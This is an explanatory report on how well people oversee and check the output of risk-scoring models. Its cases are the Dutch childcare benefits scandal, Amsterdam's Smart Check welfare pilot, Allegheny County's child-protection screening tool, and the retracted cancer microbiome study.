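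This is good evidence that being checked was dangerous however a family was chosen. But the model still contributed to the harm, because parents who would not otherwise have been checked suffered when it selected them. Single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were over-represented among those selected. Low-income families also received the largest benefits and so had the most to repay.

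The score also reached people it was never meant for. The finance ministry's 2022 letter disclosed that staff had added it to reports assessed by a screening team that helped start CAF investigations and could pass the score on to fraud teams. The ministry had told parliament the opposite four months earlier. Some staff looking for fraud could therefore see the score, although the officials who checked claims for errors did not. The accounting firm PwC later found that sharing the scores with partner organisations had not directly led to corrections or stopped payments. Still, a fraud investigator could easily have misread a score meant to indicate likely error as a sign of dishonesty.

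### Compensation in 2026

About 69,500 parents had asked for compensation by the deadline at the end of 2023. The government offered recognised victims at least €30,000 each. It had finished nearly all its full assessments by early 2026, according to its latest progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026). It is now working through claims for additional damage.

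Those claims are moving slowly. Four in five claimants choose to tell their story to a foundation, SGH, rather than use the ministry's faster online service. Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reports that SGH completes about 300 cases a month but needs to complete at least 675 for everyone entitled to extra compensation to have an offer by the end of 2027. The cost may also grow. The parliamentary questions *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026) cite a ruling published on 25 November that holds the state liable for harm to one victim's children.

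The compensation scheme seems to have made the opposite mistake from the benefits department. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reports that seven people closely involved in the assessments told the newspaper NRC that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. The ministry did not expressly deny this, but said that nobody could give a sound figure without reassessing every file. It will not reclaim the money. Erring on the side of the parents was defensible after what had happened, though there were internal warnings that it delayed help for the real victims. It also makes the number of recognised victims a rough measure of harm, including the 5,500 whom the model had selected.

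### Why the errors found prove little

Officials lowered or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70% of the applications that the model selected. This rate covers only applications that somebody checked, so it doesn't show that the model was a good detector, even though it is far above the average score of 0.05. If officials would have done the same in 60 to 70% of randomly chosen applications, the model was no better than random selection.

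In a hypothetical month with 10,000 applications, the model flags 300, and officials correct 195 of them, or 65%. The agency then draws 300 at random from the 9,700 unflagged applications and mixes them into the same queue, so the officials cannot tell which ones were flagged. The table shows two possible results.

| | Model works well | Model hardly works |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged applications corrected | 195 of 300 (65%) | 195 of 300 (65%) |
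| Random unflagged applications corrected | 15 of 300 (5%) | 180 of 300 (60%) |
| Estimated faults among all unflagged applications | 485 | 5,820 |
| Share of all faults that the model found | 29% | 3% |

The first row is the same in both columns, and an agency that investigates only flagged cases knows only that row. In the second column, the five-percentage-point gap could easily be chance, since samples of this size have a margin of error of about eight points either way. The random sample also lets the agency estimate what the model missed, which it can't do by checking only flagged cases.

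The comparison is reliable only if officials judge the claims correctly. If they count an unanswered letter as a fault, the random sample will measure how many people fail to answer letters. A second official should therefore decide whether each claim was wrong, after someone has reached the family. Objections are a poor substitute for this review, because most people do not object. The model's selections led to about 93,000 checks and perhaps 60,000 reductions or stopped payments, but only 3,700 objections.

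Under the rules of the time, checking people at random would also have exposed ordinary families to delays and ruinous debts for purely statistical reasons. An agency can avoid most of that harm by continuing to pay benefits while it checks, and by using the results to evaluate the model before using them against anyone.

Over the years, the Dutch department had some randomly chosen applications reviewed and used them as training examples. These applications might have provided the missing comparison. The 2024 study could not provide it, because it compared the model's choices with applications that the department had also considered risky, and it deliberately did not judge whether any selection was right. In 2021 the ministry concluded that staff had evaluated the model's technical performance, the handling of cases and the returns, but had not thought enough about the model's purpose or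 its output as a whole.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

The city of Amsterdam then tried to do better with Smart Check, a model for applications for social assistance, the basic Dutch welfare payment. According to the city's entry in the national algorithm register, the model used 15 data points and learned from historical data. It labelled each application "research-worthy" or "not research-worthy", and an enforcement employee then checked the label. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged*, which covers research on benefit recipients' views of such systems, lists addresses, family composition, income, assets and earlier claims among the data.

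Amsterdam avoided several of the tax authority's mistakes. The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam’s AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare* reports that the city consulted stakeholders, left out sensitive characteristics and chose an explainable boosting machine. This readable model belongs to the same family as the one Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia.

Even so, the first version wrongly singled out migrants and men. The developers reweighted the training data, making some past cases count for more and others for less to spread the errors more evenly. The city tried the model on real applications from April to July 2023, and bias reappeared, this time against Dutch nationals and women. One possible reason is that reweighting balances the errors in old cases, and new applicants can differ from the people the city investigated before.

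The model also failed to meet the city's main goal of fewer investigations, with more of them ending in a rejected application. In the pilot, the number of investigations mostly went up, and the model performed worse than it had in development. The city had said in the register that it would use the pilot to decide whether the new method was better for Amsterdammers. The method was not better on these results, and the city dropped it.

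The pilot had the same limitation as the tax authority's figures. Investigating flagged applications shows how often the model flags people wrongly, and whether it does so more often for women than men, but not which ineligible applicants it missed or whether they belonged mostly to one group. A model that seems fair in whom it wrongly flags could be quite unfair in whom it misses, and only checking a random sample of unflagged applications would reveal this.

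Some critics thought the city should never have started. *L'expérience de l'aide sociale basée sur l'IA* (Braun, Geiger and Guo, 2025) reports that Hans de Zwart, a digital rights campaigner who had informally advised the city for almost two years, was astonished to hear that it planned to assess every welfare application with an algorithm. Benefit recipients have similar doubts. In research described by the Max Planck Society, offering them a hypothetical right of appeal raised their trust in such systems only slightly. The childcare scandal gives them good reason to be cautious, because Dutch parents had a right of appeal throughout. But abandoning a model does not make the selection fair. Caseworkers still have to choose which applications to investigate, and the city would need the same random sample to find out whether they choose better than the model.

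## Child-protection screening in Allegheny County

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers who screen reports of child neglect see a computer's risk score alongside the caller's account and the family's records. During the tool's first 17 months, a technical fault made some scores wrong. The workers' decisions often fitted the correct score better than the one on the screen. This is good evidence from real work that reviewers who have their own information can catch a machine's errors.

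### From a call to a score

Pennsylvania law requires counties to investigate every report of child abuse, including physical and sexual abuse. For other reports, most of which allege neglect, a call screener recommends whether to "screen in" the family, which means sending an investigator, or to screen it out, and a supervisor reviews the recommendation. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool affects only these discretionary decisions. An investigation can end with no action, with services for the family or, as a last resort, with a court removing the child.

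Screeners read the allegation and look up the family in the county's data warehouse. Since August 2016, they have also run a tool that condenses hundreds of items from such records into a score from 1 to 20. The items cover demographics, public benefits, criminal justice, behavioural health and earlier contact with child welfare. The tool does not use what the caller said.

The first version combined two models. One estimated the chance that the child would be removed from home, and the other the chance that someone would report the child again. Screeners saw the highest score that either model gave any child in the family, so a 17 could mean a high risk of removal for one child or a high risk of another report about a sibling. The county replaced this version in December 2018 (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2019). The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) later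 described the score as an estimate of the probability that a judge will order the child's removal within two years.

The scale is easy to misread because it ranks children in twenty bands of risk. In a similar tool used in Colorado, a score of 15 out of 20 meant a 14% chance of removal within two years, and a score of 20 meant 48%.

In the first version of Allegheny's screening tool, a removal score of 18 or more triggered a "mandatory screen-in", though a screener could still screen the family out with a supervisor's approval.

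### Decisions on wrong scores

The fault arose when the tool's live database queries returned zeros instead of real values, much as the pneumonia records had used zero for a missing pulse. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores workers saw with the scores the model should have shown. Most differences were small, and about 10% of cases were off by more than five points.

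The data ran from January 2015, before the tool existed, to December 2017. The researchers left out reports that the law required the county to investigate, families already under investigation, and cases without a score. That left 11,802 referrals with 27,575 records of individual children.

Workers clearly took the tool into account. After its introduction, the overall screen-in rate stayed at about 45%, but the rate for cases with a correct removal score of at least 18 rose from 58% to 71%.

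Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers screened in for investigation almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest. If workers had followed only the displayed score, the two rates would have been the same. Investigators later accepted more than half of the underestimated cases for services, compared with 15% of the others, which suggests that the workers had good reason to screen them in. Workers also screened in the highest-risk cases at about the same rate however low the displayed score was, even when the removal score was more than 12 points too low.

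Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. Except at the top of the scale, they treated an inflated score much like a correct score of the same value. At the top, they screened in 57% of the cases wrongly given a mandatory flag, compared with 66% of all flagged cases.

These results are limited because the fault had not affected cases at random, as the same researchers found in a 2022 follow-up. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) analysed 23,626 referrals with a regression that controlled for the month, the worker and the type of allegation. Among cases with the same correct score, those whose displayed score was too low had about 1.7 times the odds of being screened in. Once screened in, they had about 2.8 times the odds of leading to services or a reopened case. These families apparently had more serious problems than even the correct score indicated.

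Workers might therefore have investigated many of these families whatever score they saw. The study is strong evidence that workers did not blindly follow the scores, but it cannot show how much the wrong scores influenced them. Some workers may have screened out a child because of a falsely low score, even though others resisted. Measuring that influence would require showing different workers the right and wrong scores for the same referrals, which De-Arteaga and colleagues considered unethical with real children.

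In the follow-up, workers screened in families with wrong mandatory flags more often than unflagged families at similar real risk, and the resulting investigations led to services less often. This comparison is more informative than the one between the 57% and 66% rates, which makes workers appear to have resisted the wrong flags. The pattern hints at automation bias, but there were only 41 wrongly flagged cases, and the difference in screening did not meet the researchers' threshold for statistical significance.

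The study also does not provide a true catch rate, because a "correct" score was only what the model would have produced from the right inputs, and that score could still be wrong for the child.

### Why workers could resist the scores

De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the result mainly to the information workers had. If the tool counted a family's earlier contacts with the agency as zero, the screener could still find them in the data system. The screener also had the caller's account, which was not used to calculate the score. The Dutch benefit officials also had a family's records, but they had no allegation to guide their search.

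Workers could make a sound decision without recognising that a score was wrong. A screener who hears that a toddler is home alone at night and finds two earlier removals on file has reason to send an investigator whether the score is 6 or 16. This may be why workers could make better decisions than the faulty scores suggested, apparently without discovering the fault, which the county later found and fixed.

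The workers also had wide discretion, since the score was one input among several. The only real hint of automation bias comes from mandatory flags, which workers needed a supervisor's approval to override. This is consistent with the idea that discretion helped, but 41 cases are too few to establish it.

Many of the workers had learned to screen calls before the tool existed, so they were used to interpreting the records themselves. De-Arteaga and colleagues were unsure whether people hired later would do as well. The question matters more in 2026, because screeners hired in the past ten years have never done the job without a score.

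The score came without an explanation. A list of the model's inputs might have exposed the false zeros, but it might also have looked so complete that workers didn't open the original records.

### Trials in other counties

Resisting bad scores is only useful if workers also benefit from good ones. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) tested whether they do in a large Colorado county whose tool also predicts removal within two years. Between November 2020 and March 2022, Grimon and Mills randomly assigned households so that screening teams could see the score for some families but not others. The trial covered 4,681 children. Teams of about five people discussed each report and wrote down the score in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

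Children in the group with scores went on to have 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, or about 13 per 100 children instead of 17. The p-value was 0.068, so this result alone could plausibly be due to chance. An index combining six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment also improved, by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The researchers had specified the six measures in advance but not how to combine them. All six improved, which makes a real benefit likely, though its size is very uncertain.

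Screening teams got better at choosing which children to investigate when they had the tool, though not because they followed its score. They investigated about 30% of children with or without it, and children with high scores were no more likely to get a visit than before. But the children they screened out with the tool later had fewer worrying hospital visits than those screened out without it, and investigators more often found injuries on the children they visited.

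With the tool, teams were more likely to mention siblings and custody in their meeting notes, and to use words that separated new events from old ones. Grimon and Mills think the tool helped because a quick summary of the family's history left workers more time to consider how the present allegation fitted into it. The county had deliberately limited the tool's data, so workers knew that judging the allegation was their job. The benefits were concentrated in difficult cases, such as those where teams expressed uncertainty in their notes.

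Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the county had simply investigated the children with the highest scores. Workers with the tool did better than even a generous estimate for the algorithm alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial had no algorithm-only group because state law sometimes requires an investigation regardless of the score. Their claim that people and the algorithm together would outperform automation is therefore less certain than the comparison with unaided workers.

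When workers judge independently, a score can also have little effect. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, transcribed meetings on 207 referrals in Douglas County, Colorado, where some teams could see a score after their initial discussion. These teams called middling scores "useless", accepted scores that matched their views without question, and usually explained away those that didn't, often by saying that the model relied too much on the past or lacked context.

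The researchers found only two decisions that a high score had changed. In one, a team had screened out a report of physical abuse, then saw a score of 16 and reconsidered some cuts that might have been scratches. Workers who explain away nearly every disagreement with the tool will resist correct scores as well as wrong ones. Allegheny's workers were not doing this, since their decisions moved closer to the correct scores after the tool arrived.

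*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised evaluation of 4,752 child referrals in a third setting, Northampton County, where supervisors were deciding which cases needed closer scrutiny. Supervisors who saw the risk score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and provided more services, and there were fewer later reports of maltreatment. These results are evidence that the tool is useful, but fewer reports are weaker evidence of safety than fewer injuries would be, partly because a child in foster care is around different people who might report maltreatment.

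### Racial disparities

About 13.5% of Allegheny County's residents are Black, but more than half of the reports involve a Black child. Studies of whether the tool narrows or widens this disparity seem to disagree, largely because they compare different things.

One group of researchers asked what would happen if the tool made the decisions alone. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities*, reran their earlier study after the county sent them better data. These are the shares of children screened in:

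| | Black children | White children | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

Workers using the tool produced a much smaller gap than the tool would have produced alone. Part of the difference arises because the hypothetical rule investigates more children overall, including everyone in the high-risk group. When Fogliato and colleagues held the number of children investigated constant, the gap was still 15 points for the tool alone, compared with 9 points for workers using it. The gap was also 9 points before the tool was introduced. These figures suggest that workers prevented the tool from widening the existing disparity but did not reduce it.

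The rerun also changed a finding about accuracy. In the first analysis, the tool alone was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than workers using it, while in the second it was 2 points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think their data can show which is better.

Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, dismiss the tool-alone comparison as purely theoretical because the county never meant the tool to work without people. They compared decisions from before and after the tool was introduced, using data from 2010 to 2020, and estimate that it reduced the 11-point screening gap by 3.3 points. The gap in removals within three months fell by about 1.7 points, or nearly half.

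Two of the three authors helped develop the tool, which is a reason to want an independent replication, but their study covers many more years than the others. It includes the second version of the tool, whereas the data used by Fogliato and colleagues end in 2017, which may explain some of the disagreement. The reduction was concentrated among high-risk referrals. De-Arteaga and colleagues had earlier found that screening rates in that group rose for both races, and slightly more for white children. A gap can therefore narrow because the county investigates more white families, even if it investigates no fewer Black families.

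Grimon and Mills found a much larger effect in Colorado, where access to the score nearly eliminated a 60-point gap among children with low scores. But their trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups they compared had as few as 23.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 502* describes an ACLU analysis that found the tool led to higher screen-in rates for Black families and gave higher risk scores to households with disabled residents. A worker can disregard an inflated score only after noticing what inflated it.

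### Objections and the county's replies

The most basic objection is that the tool predicts what the agency and the courts will do, not whether a child will be harmed. A prediction of "no removal" counts as correct when a child is abused but nobody reports it, and a high score counts as correct when a court removes a child unnecessarily. Investigating a family can also make removal more likely, since investigators may find problems that would otherwise have stayed hidden.

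The county has changed its description of what the score predicts. An older page from the Allegheny County Department of Human Services says that the score predicts "future involvement in child welfare". The department's current page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, says that the score estimates the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". The older wording is more accurate, and a screener who takes the score as a direct estimate of harm is reading more into it than the model measured.

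The best answer to the objection that a child's removal from home is a poor substitute for harm comes from Colorado, where higher scores also predicted more hospital visits associated with maltreatment. The developers had not used hospital records to build that tool, so the result suggests that removal is a reasonable but imperfect substitute, at least there.

Families may also dispute the data. An old report may have been malicious, or it may concern a parent the child no longer lives with. Workers in one Douglas County meeting thought a score was too high for the latter reason. Public service records also contain more about families who have needed help from the state. County staff told Stapleton and colleagues that one of the codes used to identify children contained errors. At the screening stage, the family has usually had no chance to correct any of this, and a family that the county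 screens out may never learn that someone reported it.

Erin Dalton, the director of the county's human services department, defends the tool. In an Associated Press investigation republished by the Pulitzer Center, she said workers should not have to make some 14,000 to 16,000 screening decisions a year with "incredibly imperfect information". That is a fair criticism of unaided screening, but the tool draws on the same imperfect records. An ethical review cited by the county found the tool appropriate, particularly because it was more accurate than earlier approaches. As of October 2026, the county says the tool is still in use and is there to "support, not replace" professional judgement.

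That defence depends on workers overriding the score well, and they can make mistakes. In Colorado, when teams could not see the scores, the children with a score of 20 whom they screened out later had worrying hospital visits far more often than average. When teams could see the scores, the children with a 20 whom they still screened out fared only slightly worse than average. Seeing the score apparently helped teams tell which of these children they could safely screen out, though the estimate is imprecise.

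Screeners in Allegheny have had little chance to learn which of their overrides were wrong. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that before the county introduced the tool, screeners did not find out what happened to the families they had screened in or out. Unless the county has changed this, a worker who wrongly dismisses a high score will learn of the mistake only if somebody reports the child again and the same worker sees the file.

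## The retracted cancer microbiome study

A prominent 2020 study of microbes in tumours reported that microbial DNA could distinguish nearly every type of cancer from the others. Many of these patterns came from the data processing itself, whereas the asthma rule described a real pattern that was easy to misread. Scientists who relied on the study had years to examine it, but many worked from processed data in which they couldn't see its errors. Allegheny County's screeners, by contrast, could resist a wrong score because they also had the caller's account and the family's records.

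### From tumour samples to microbial signatures

Sequencing a tissue sample produces millions of short pieces of DNA sequence, called reads. Most reads from a tumour are human, but some come from any bacteria or viruses in the sample. In *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach*, Poore, Kopylova and colleagues (2020) searched for microbial reads in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large American archive of tumour, tissue and blood samples. Other researchers had built the archive to study human genes.

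The team started with the reads that did not match a reference copy of the human genome. Kraken, a program that identifies organisms from their DNA, compared these reads with 59,974 microbial genomes, looking for exact matches at least 31 DNA letters long. This produced a table of how many reads each of 17,625 samples had from each of 1,993 genera, or groups of related species. The team then normalised the table, adjusting the counts to remove differences caused by the laboratories and hospitals that had handled the samples. Finally, it trained machine-learning models to tell each type of cancer from all the others.

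The models worked for 32 of the 33 cancer types, and most were 95 to 100% accurate. Other models could identify 20 types of cancer from microbial DNA in patients' blood. The team also distinguished 69 healthy people from 100 patients with prostate, lung or skin cancer using blood plasma alone, which suggested that a single blood test might one day detect many cancers.

Poore and colleagues knew that bacteria from skin and laboratory supplies get into samples, and their strictest analysis discarded up to 92.3% of the data to remove contamination. This step targeted contaminating microbes, but the larger problem was reads that did not come from microbes at all.

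### Human DNA counted as bacteria

Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, reanalyzed the original reads for 1,255 samples from three types of cancer. They found that the first filtering step had left an average of 1.4 to 3.3 million human reads in each sample, depending on the cancer. The archive had used older, incomplete versions of the human genome, so many human reads did not match it and were classified as non-human.

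These leftover human reads caused errors because the microbial database contained some human DNA. Many of its bacterial genomes were unfinished drafts, and some drafts include stretches of human DNA mislabelled as bacterial. The team had also left the human genome out of the database, so when a human read matched one of the mislabelled stretches, Kraken counted it as bacterial.

Gihawi and colleagues traced the error in one bladder tumour, for which the original study had reported 327,985 reads of *Streptococcus*. Using a database of finished genomes that included the human genome, they found only one. They then compared the tumour's supposedly non-human reads with 10,270 *Streptococcus* genomes, including drafts, and got 1.4 million matches, 98.1% of which also matched human DNA. Adding the human genome to that database cut the matches to 10,792.

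Ge, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples*, extended the comparison to 4,550 samples and found that half of the original counts they checked were at least 56 times too high. They explain that some human sequences occur in very many copies across the human genome. If a bacterial genome wrongly contains just one of these sequences, reads from all the copies will match it, which can add hundreds of thousands of false matches in a single sample.

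### A signature made from zeros

Inflated counts alone do not explain the models' accuracy, since every tumour contains human DNA. Gihawi and colleagues found a second error in the normalised table, where microbes that were almost entirely absent had values that differed by cancer type.

The most important microbe in one model for adrenocortical carcinoma, a cancer of the adrenal gland, was a virus called *Hepandensovirus*. In the raw table, only one of the 17,625 samples had any reads from it, and that sample had two. After normalisation, 71 of the 79 adrenal tumours had exactly the same value, 3.078874655, although none of these 71 had any reads from the virus. Only 77 other samples had a value that low, so a rule that selected every sample at or below it would pick 148 samples. About half of those would be adrenal tumours, which make up less than 0.5% of the table.

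An invented example shows how a reasonable correction can do this. Suppose all the lung tumours in an archive come from hospital A, all the kidney tumours come from hospital B, and none of the tumours contains a certain virus. The program converts counts to logarithms. Zero has no logarithm, so the program first adds half a read to every count, which turns each zero into log₂(0.5), or −1. Hospital A's laboratory method picks up more DNA from most microbes, and its values are on average 2 units higher than hospital B's. To make the hospitals comparable, the program subtracts 1 from all of A's values and adds 1 to all of B's.

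| | Lung tumours (hospital A) | Kidney tumours (hospital B) |
|---|---|---|
| Reads from the virus | 0 | 0 |
| Logarithm after adding half a read | −1 | −1 |
| Correction for the hospital | −1 | +1 |
| Normalised value | −2 | 0 |

The correction makes sense for microbes that are present, but for the absent virus it turns identical zeros into values that identify the hospital that supplied the sample. Each hospital supplied only one type of cancer, so the value also indicates the diagnosis, and a model can identify every lung tumour by checking for values below −1.

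The team's method, Voom-SNM, is more complicated, and Gihawi and colleagues could not say exactly where it went wrong. The team had not given the program the cancer types, but had set it to correct for the sequencing centre and the hospital, which were closely linked to cancer type. *Rethinking the tumor microbiome* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that ten cancer types came only from the University of North Carolina's sequencing centre, and that Washington University's centre handled only four.

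Gihawi and colleagues tested how much of the accuracy could come from such values. They selected 12,803 tumours and 66 genera for which every raw count was zero, so a model using the raw counts could only have performed at chance. They then replaced the zeros with the normalised values and ran the original team's code. The median model correctly identified 94% of the tumours of its type and correctly rejected 90% of the others. Of the 32 models, 14 ranked tumours at least as well as the published versions.

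### Why the test scores stayed high

Researchers normally test a model on samples held back from training. This shows whether the model has memorised its training samples, but it cannot reveal an error that affects the whole dataset.

Suppose the invented archive has 100 tumours of each type, and the researchers train a model on 70 of each and test it on the other 30 of each. The lung tumours in the test set also came from hospital A, so their value for the virus is −2, while the kidney tumours have a value of 0, and the model classifies all 60 correctly. Splitting the samples before normalising them would not prevent this if the program then made the same hospital corrections to both sets.

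The perfect score correctly measures how well the model separates these two groups of samples, but it is not evidence that the groups have different microbes. A better test would use a third hospital that treats both cancers. All its samples would receive the same correction, so the virus would have the same value in each. The model would give every tumour the same diagnosis and would be right half the time if there were equal numbers of each cancer.

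### Strange organisms and raw counts

The organisms' names first made the critics suspicious. Steven Salzberg, the senior author of the 2023 critique, said of *Hepandensovirus* in Retraction Watch's *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article linking microbial DNA* (2024), "Well, that's a shrimp virus!" Zhu and colleagues note that the most important microbe for recognising bladder cancer was *Leucothrix*, which lives mainly on seaweed, and for prostate cancer it was *Ignicoccus*, which lives in hot vents on the deep sea floor.

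Gihawi and colleagues used these names to choose which microbes to look up in the raw table, where they found the zeros. They could check the table because the original team had published its raw counts, normalised values and code. They did not treat the names alone as enough to invalidate the study, since a strange name might, for instance, be a wrong label for a real microbe.

Even a raw count can mislead a reviewer who does not know which part of the genome the reads match. A later study of fungi in the same archive, by some of the same researchers, reported 656,503 reads from *Trichosporon asahii* in one lung sample. When Ge and colleagues compared all of that sample's reads with the fungus's genome, 99.99% of the matches fell on the same 80-letter stretch. Most of that stretch was an artificial sequence used in the sequencing process, which had ended up in the published genome by mistake.

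By contrast, *The landscape of microbial associations in human cancer* (Gihawi, Wood and colleagues, 2025) reports only 172 reads from HTLV-1, a virus linked to leukaemia, in a patient with breast cancer. Those reads were spread across the whole viral genome and came from both tumour and blood. They are much better evidence of an infection than the 656,503 fungal reads, but a table of totals alone would make the fungus look far more certain.

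### The authors' defence

The original team replied in February 2024 in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation* (Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues, 2024). They objected that the complete human genome used by their critics did not exist when they did the original study. That is a fair answer to a charge of carelessness, but it does not make the counts right. The team could also have limited the errors by including an older version of the human genome in their database, as Kraken's standard database does.

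They also found human DNA in about 1% of the microbial genomes they had used. Even that small share could matter, because one mislabelled sequence can attract so many reads. But when they removed all 145 affected genera, their models did about as well as before. This is good evidence that the human reads they could trace to those genera were not the main source of the models' accuracy.

Their best argument against the second error was that models trained on raw counts from a single sequencing centre performed as well as models trained on normalised data from the same centre. If normalisation had created the whole signal, the models using raw counts should have failed.

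Samples from a single centre still came from different hospitals. In their 2025 study, Gihawi and colleagues tried to predict cancer type from administrative details, without any microbial data. Within a single centre, the code for the site that supplied the tissue alone gave a median score of 0.92, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model could therefore do well on raw counts by picking up traces of how each hospital handled its samples. Sepich-Poore and colleagues acknowledged that cancer types were unevenly spread across centres and hospitals, but considered the practical effect minimal.

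They also shuffled the cancer labels, a common check on this kind of model, and showed that accuracy fell. In the invented example, shuffling the labels would break the link between a value of −2 and lung cancer, and accuracy would fall to about 50%. It would fall just as far if lung tumours did contain different microbes, so the check cannot show whether the signal comes from biology or from the hospital.

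Two of the reply's co-authors later made a narrower objection. Austin and Korem (2025), in *Compositional transformations can reasonably introduce phenotype-associated values into sparse features*, argue that a normalised zero can carry legitimate information about the rest of a sample. They simulated two groups of samples and applied a common transformation, which replaces each zero with a tiny number, divides it by the sample's average abundance (a geometric mean) and takes the natural logarithm. The median averages were 0.018 in one group and 0.0009 in the other, so the same empty microbe received different values:

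ln(0.000001 ÷ 0.018) ≈ −9.8

ln(0.000001 ÷ 0.0009) ≈ −6.8

The transformation used no labels and no information from other samples, so the difference reflects a real one between the groups as a whole, though it gives no information about the empty microbe. This weakens the all-zero experiment as proof that normalisation had leaked the cancer type. Austin and Korem add that they have not validated the original study. The cancer counts they reanalysed were also the inflated ones, so a difference between whole samples in that table may come more from leftover human DNA or laboratory methods than from microbes.

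### The retraction and the papers built on the data

*Nature* retracted the paper on 26 June 2024 with the agreement of all its authors. According to the notice, a new expert review confirmed that "some of the findings" were affected and that the data no longer supported the corresponding conclusions. *Cancer blood test concepts may be based on flawed science*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that Rob Knight, who led the study, called the retraction warranted but maintained that the major conclusions were true.

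By then other papers had cited the study 610 times, and it had helped to launch Micronoma, a biotechnology start-up. More than a dozen research teams had downloaded its data to look for further links between microbes and cancer. One team reported that a set of 15 microbes could predict survival in breast cancer. Its model included *Methanothermus*, another organism from deep-sea vents.

Authors and publishers have since withdrawn or questioned some of this work. In *Retraction Note*, Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin withdrew a paper on predicting survival and drug response because they could not reproduce their results with an updated method. In an *Expression of Concern* (2024), the journal *iMeta* warned readers about a paper on microbes and survival in adrenocortical carcinoma, the cancer that the shrimp virus had seemed to identify. The researchers agreed to reanalyse their data.

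The peer reviewers and the teams that reused the data were experts, and they had far more time than a police officer answering an armed-person call. But peer reviewers usually judge a paper by its description of the methods, its charts and its test scores. Two cancers can look clearly separated on a chart of normalised values even when every raw value was zero. A reviewer would have had to open the raw table to see the zeros, and somebody had to reanalyse the original reads to find the human DNA.

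The teams that used the normalised table had less excuse, because the raw counts were also public. This resembles the weak form of automation bias, in which people do not consult available evidence. Zhu and colleagues blame a gap between disciplines. They argue that cancer researchers often overlook the peculiarities of microbial data, such as the very large number of zeros, while microbiologists may not know the structure of large cancer archives. That may explain some of the later papers, but it cannot fully explain the original one, because Knight was a leading microbiome researcher.

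### What later studies find in tumours

Gihawi and colleagues' 2025 study looked for microbes in tumours from 8,908 patients with 22 types of cancer. The samples came from the British 100,000 Genomes Project, where differences between laboratories were small enough that the team did not need to correct for them. The models had a median score of 0.85 on the same 0.5-to-1 scale, but their median positive predictive value was only 0.18. This means that when a typical model assigned a tumour to a cancer type, it was wrong about four times in five. Only the model for colorectal cancer was reliable, with a predictive value of 0.95.

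Dohlman, Mjelle and colleagues (2026), in *Biodiversity and biogeography of the multi-kingdom cancer microbiome*, first tested their method on samples with known contents. In a simulated sample of purely human DNA, filtering with an older reference genome left 5 million human reads, while their new method left none. They then applied it to 16,369 tumour genomes from the same British project and discarded microbes that appeared about equally often in every type of cancer, since these were probably contaminants. This rule could also discard a microbe that really lives in many kinds of tumour. In most cancers the remaining signal was no stronger than background, but tumours of the mouth, throat, oesophagus, stomach and bowel often contained communities of microbes.

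The two studies drew on the same project, so their agreement is not fully independent. But Gihawi and colleagues also found the colorectal pattern in the American archive and in a third collection. *Microbiome analysis of 940 lung cancers in never-smokers*, which used different patients, found no clinically relevant associations.

A comparison with another laboratory technique also counts against the retracted method. *Intratumoral bacteria are immunosuppressive and promote immunotherapy resistance*, a 2026 study of head and neck cancer, compared estimates of bacteria in mouth tumours with results from sequencing a bacterial marker gene. The retracted method's estimates were uncorrelated with the sequencing results (−0.03), whereas those from another method for analysing the archive's data agreed with them well (0.73). This comparison can expose errors that held-out samples cannot, because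 the marker-gene results do not pass through the same human-read filter, database or normalisation.

Some patterns in the original study were real. The study found high levels of human papillomavirus, which causes nearly all cervical cancers, in tumours where doctors had already diagnosed the virus. Ge and colleagues confirmed the link with their stricter method, finding more than 1,000 reads from the virus in 50 of 64 cervical tumours but in only one of 66 non-tumour samples from cervical cancer patients. A reviewer who checked only this well-known virus would have seen a correct result and might have trusted the rest of the table.

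## Experiments on doctors checking faulty AI

Real incidents rarely show what share of errors reviewers catch. Even with the cancer microbiome data, critics had to reanalyse the original sequencing reads to find the errors. Several teams have therefore tested doctors by deliberately putting errors in AI output. The doctors often know enough to recognise a wrong answer, but they still accept many wrong answers.

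### A heart-sound aid that stopped working

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November, describes an experiment with 48 German-speaking physicians. Each physician listened to 40 recorded heart sounds, saw them as graphs on a screen, and classified them as normal or abnormal with help from an AI aid that labelled every recording. The researchers told participants that the aid had been 96% accurate in validation, but they had edited its labels by hand so that it got worse over four blocks of ten recordings.

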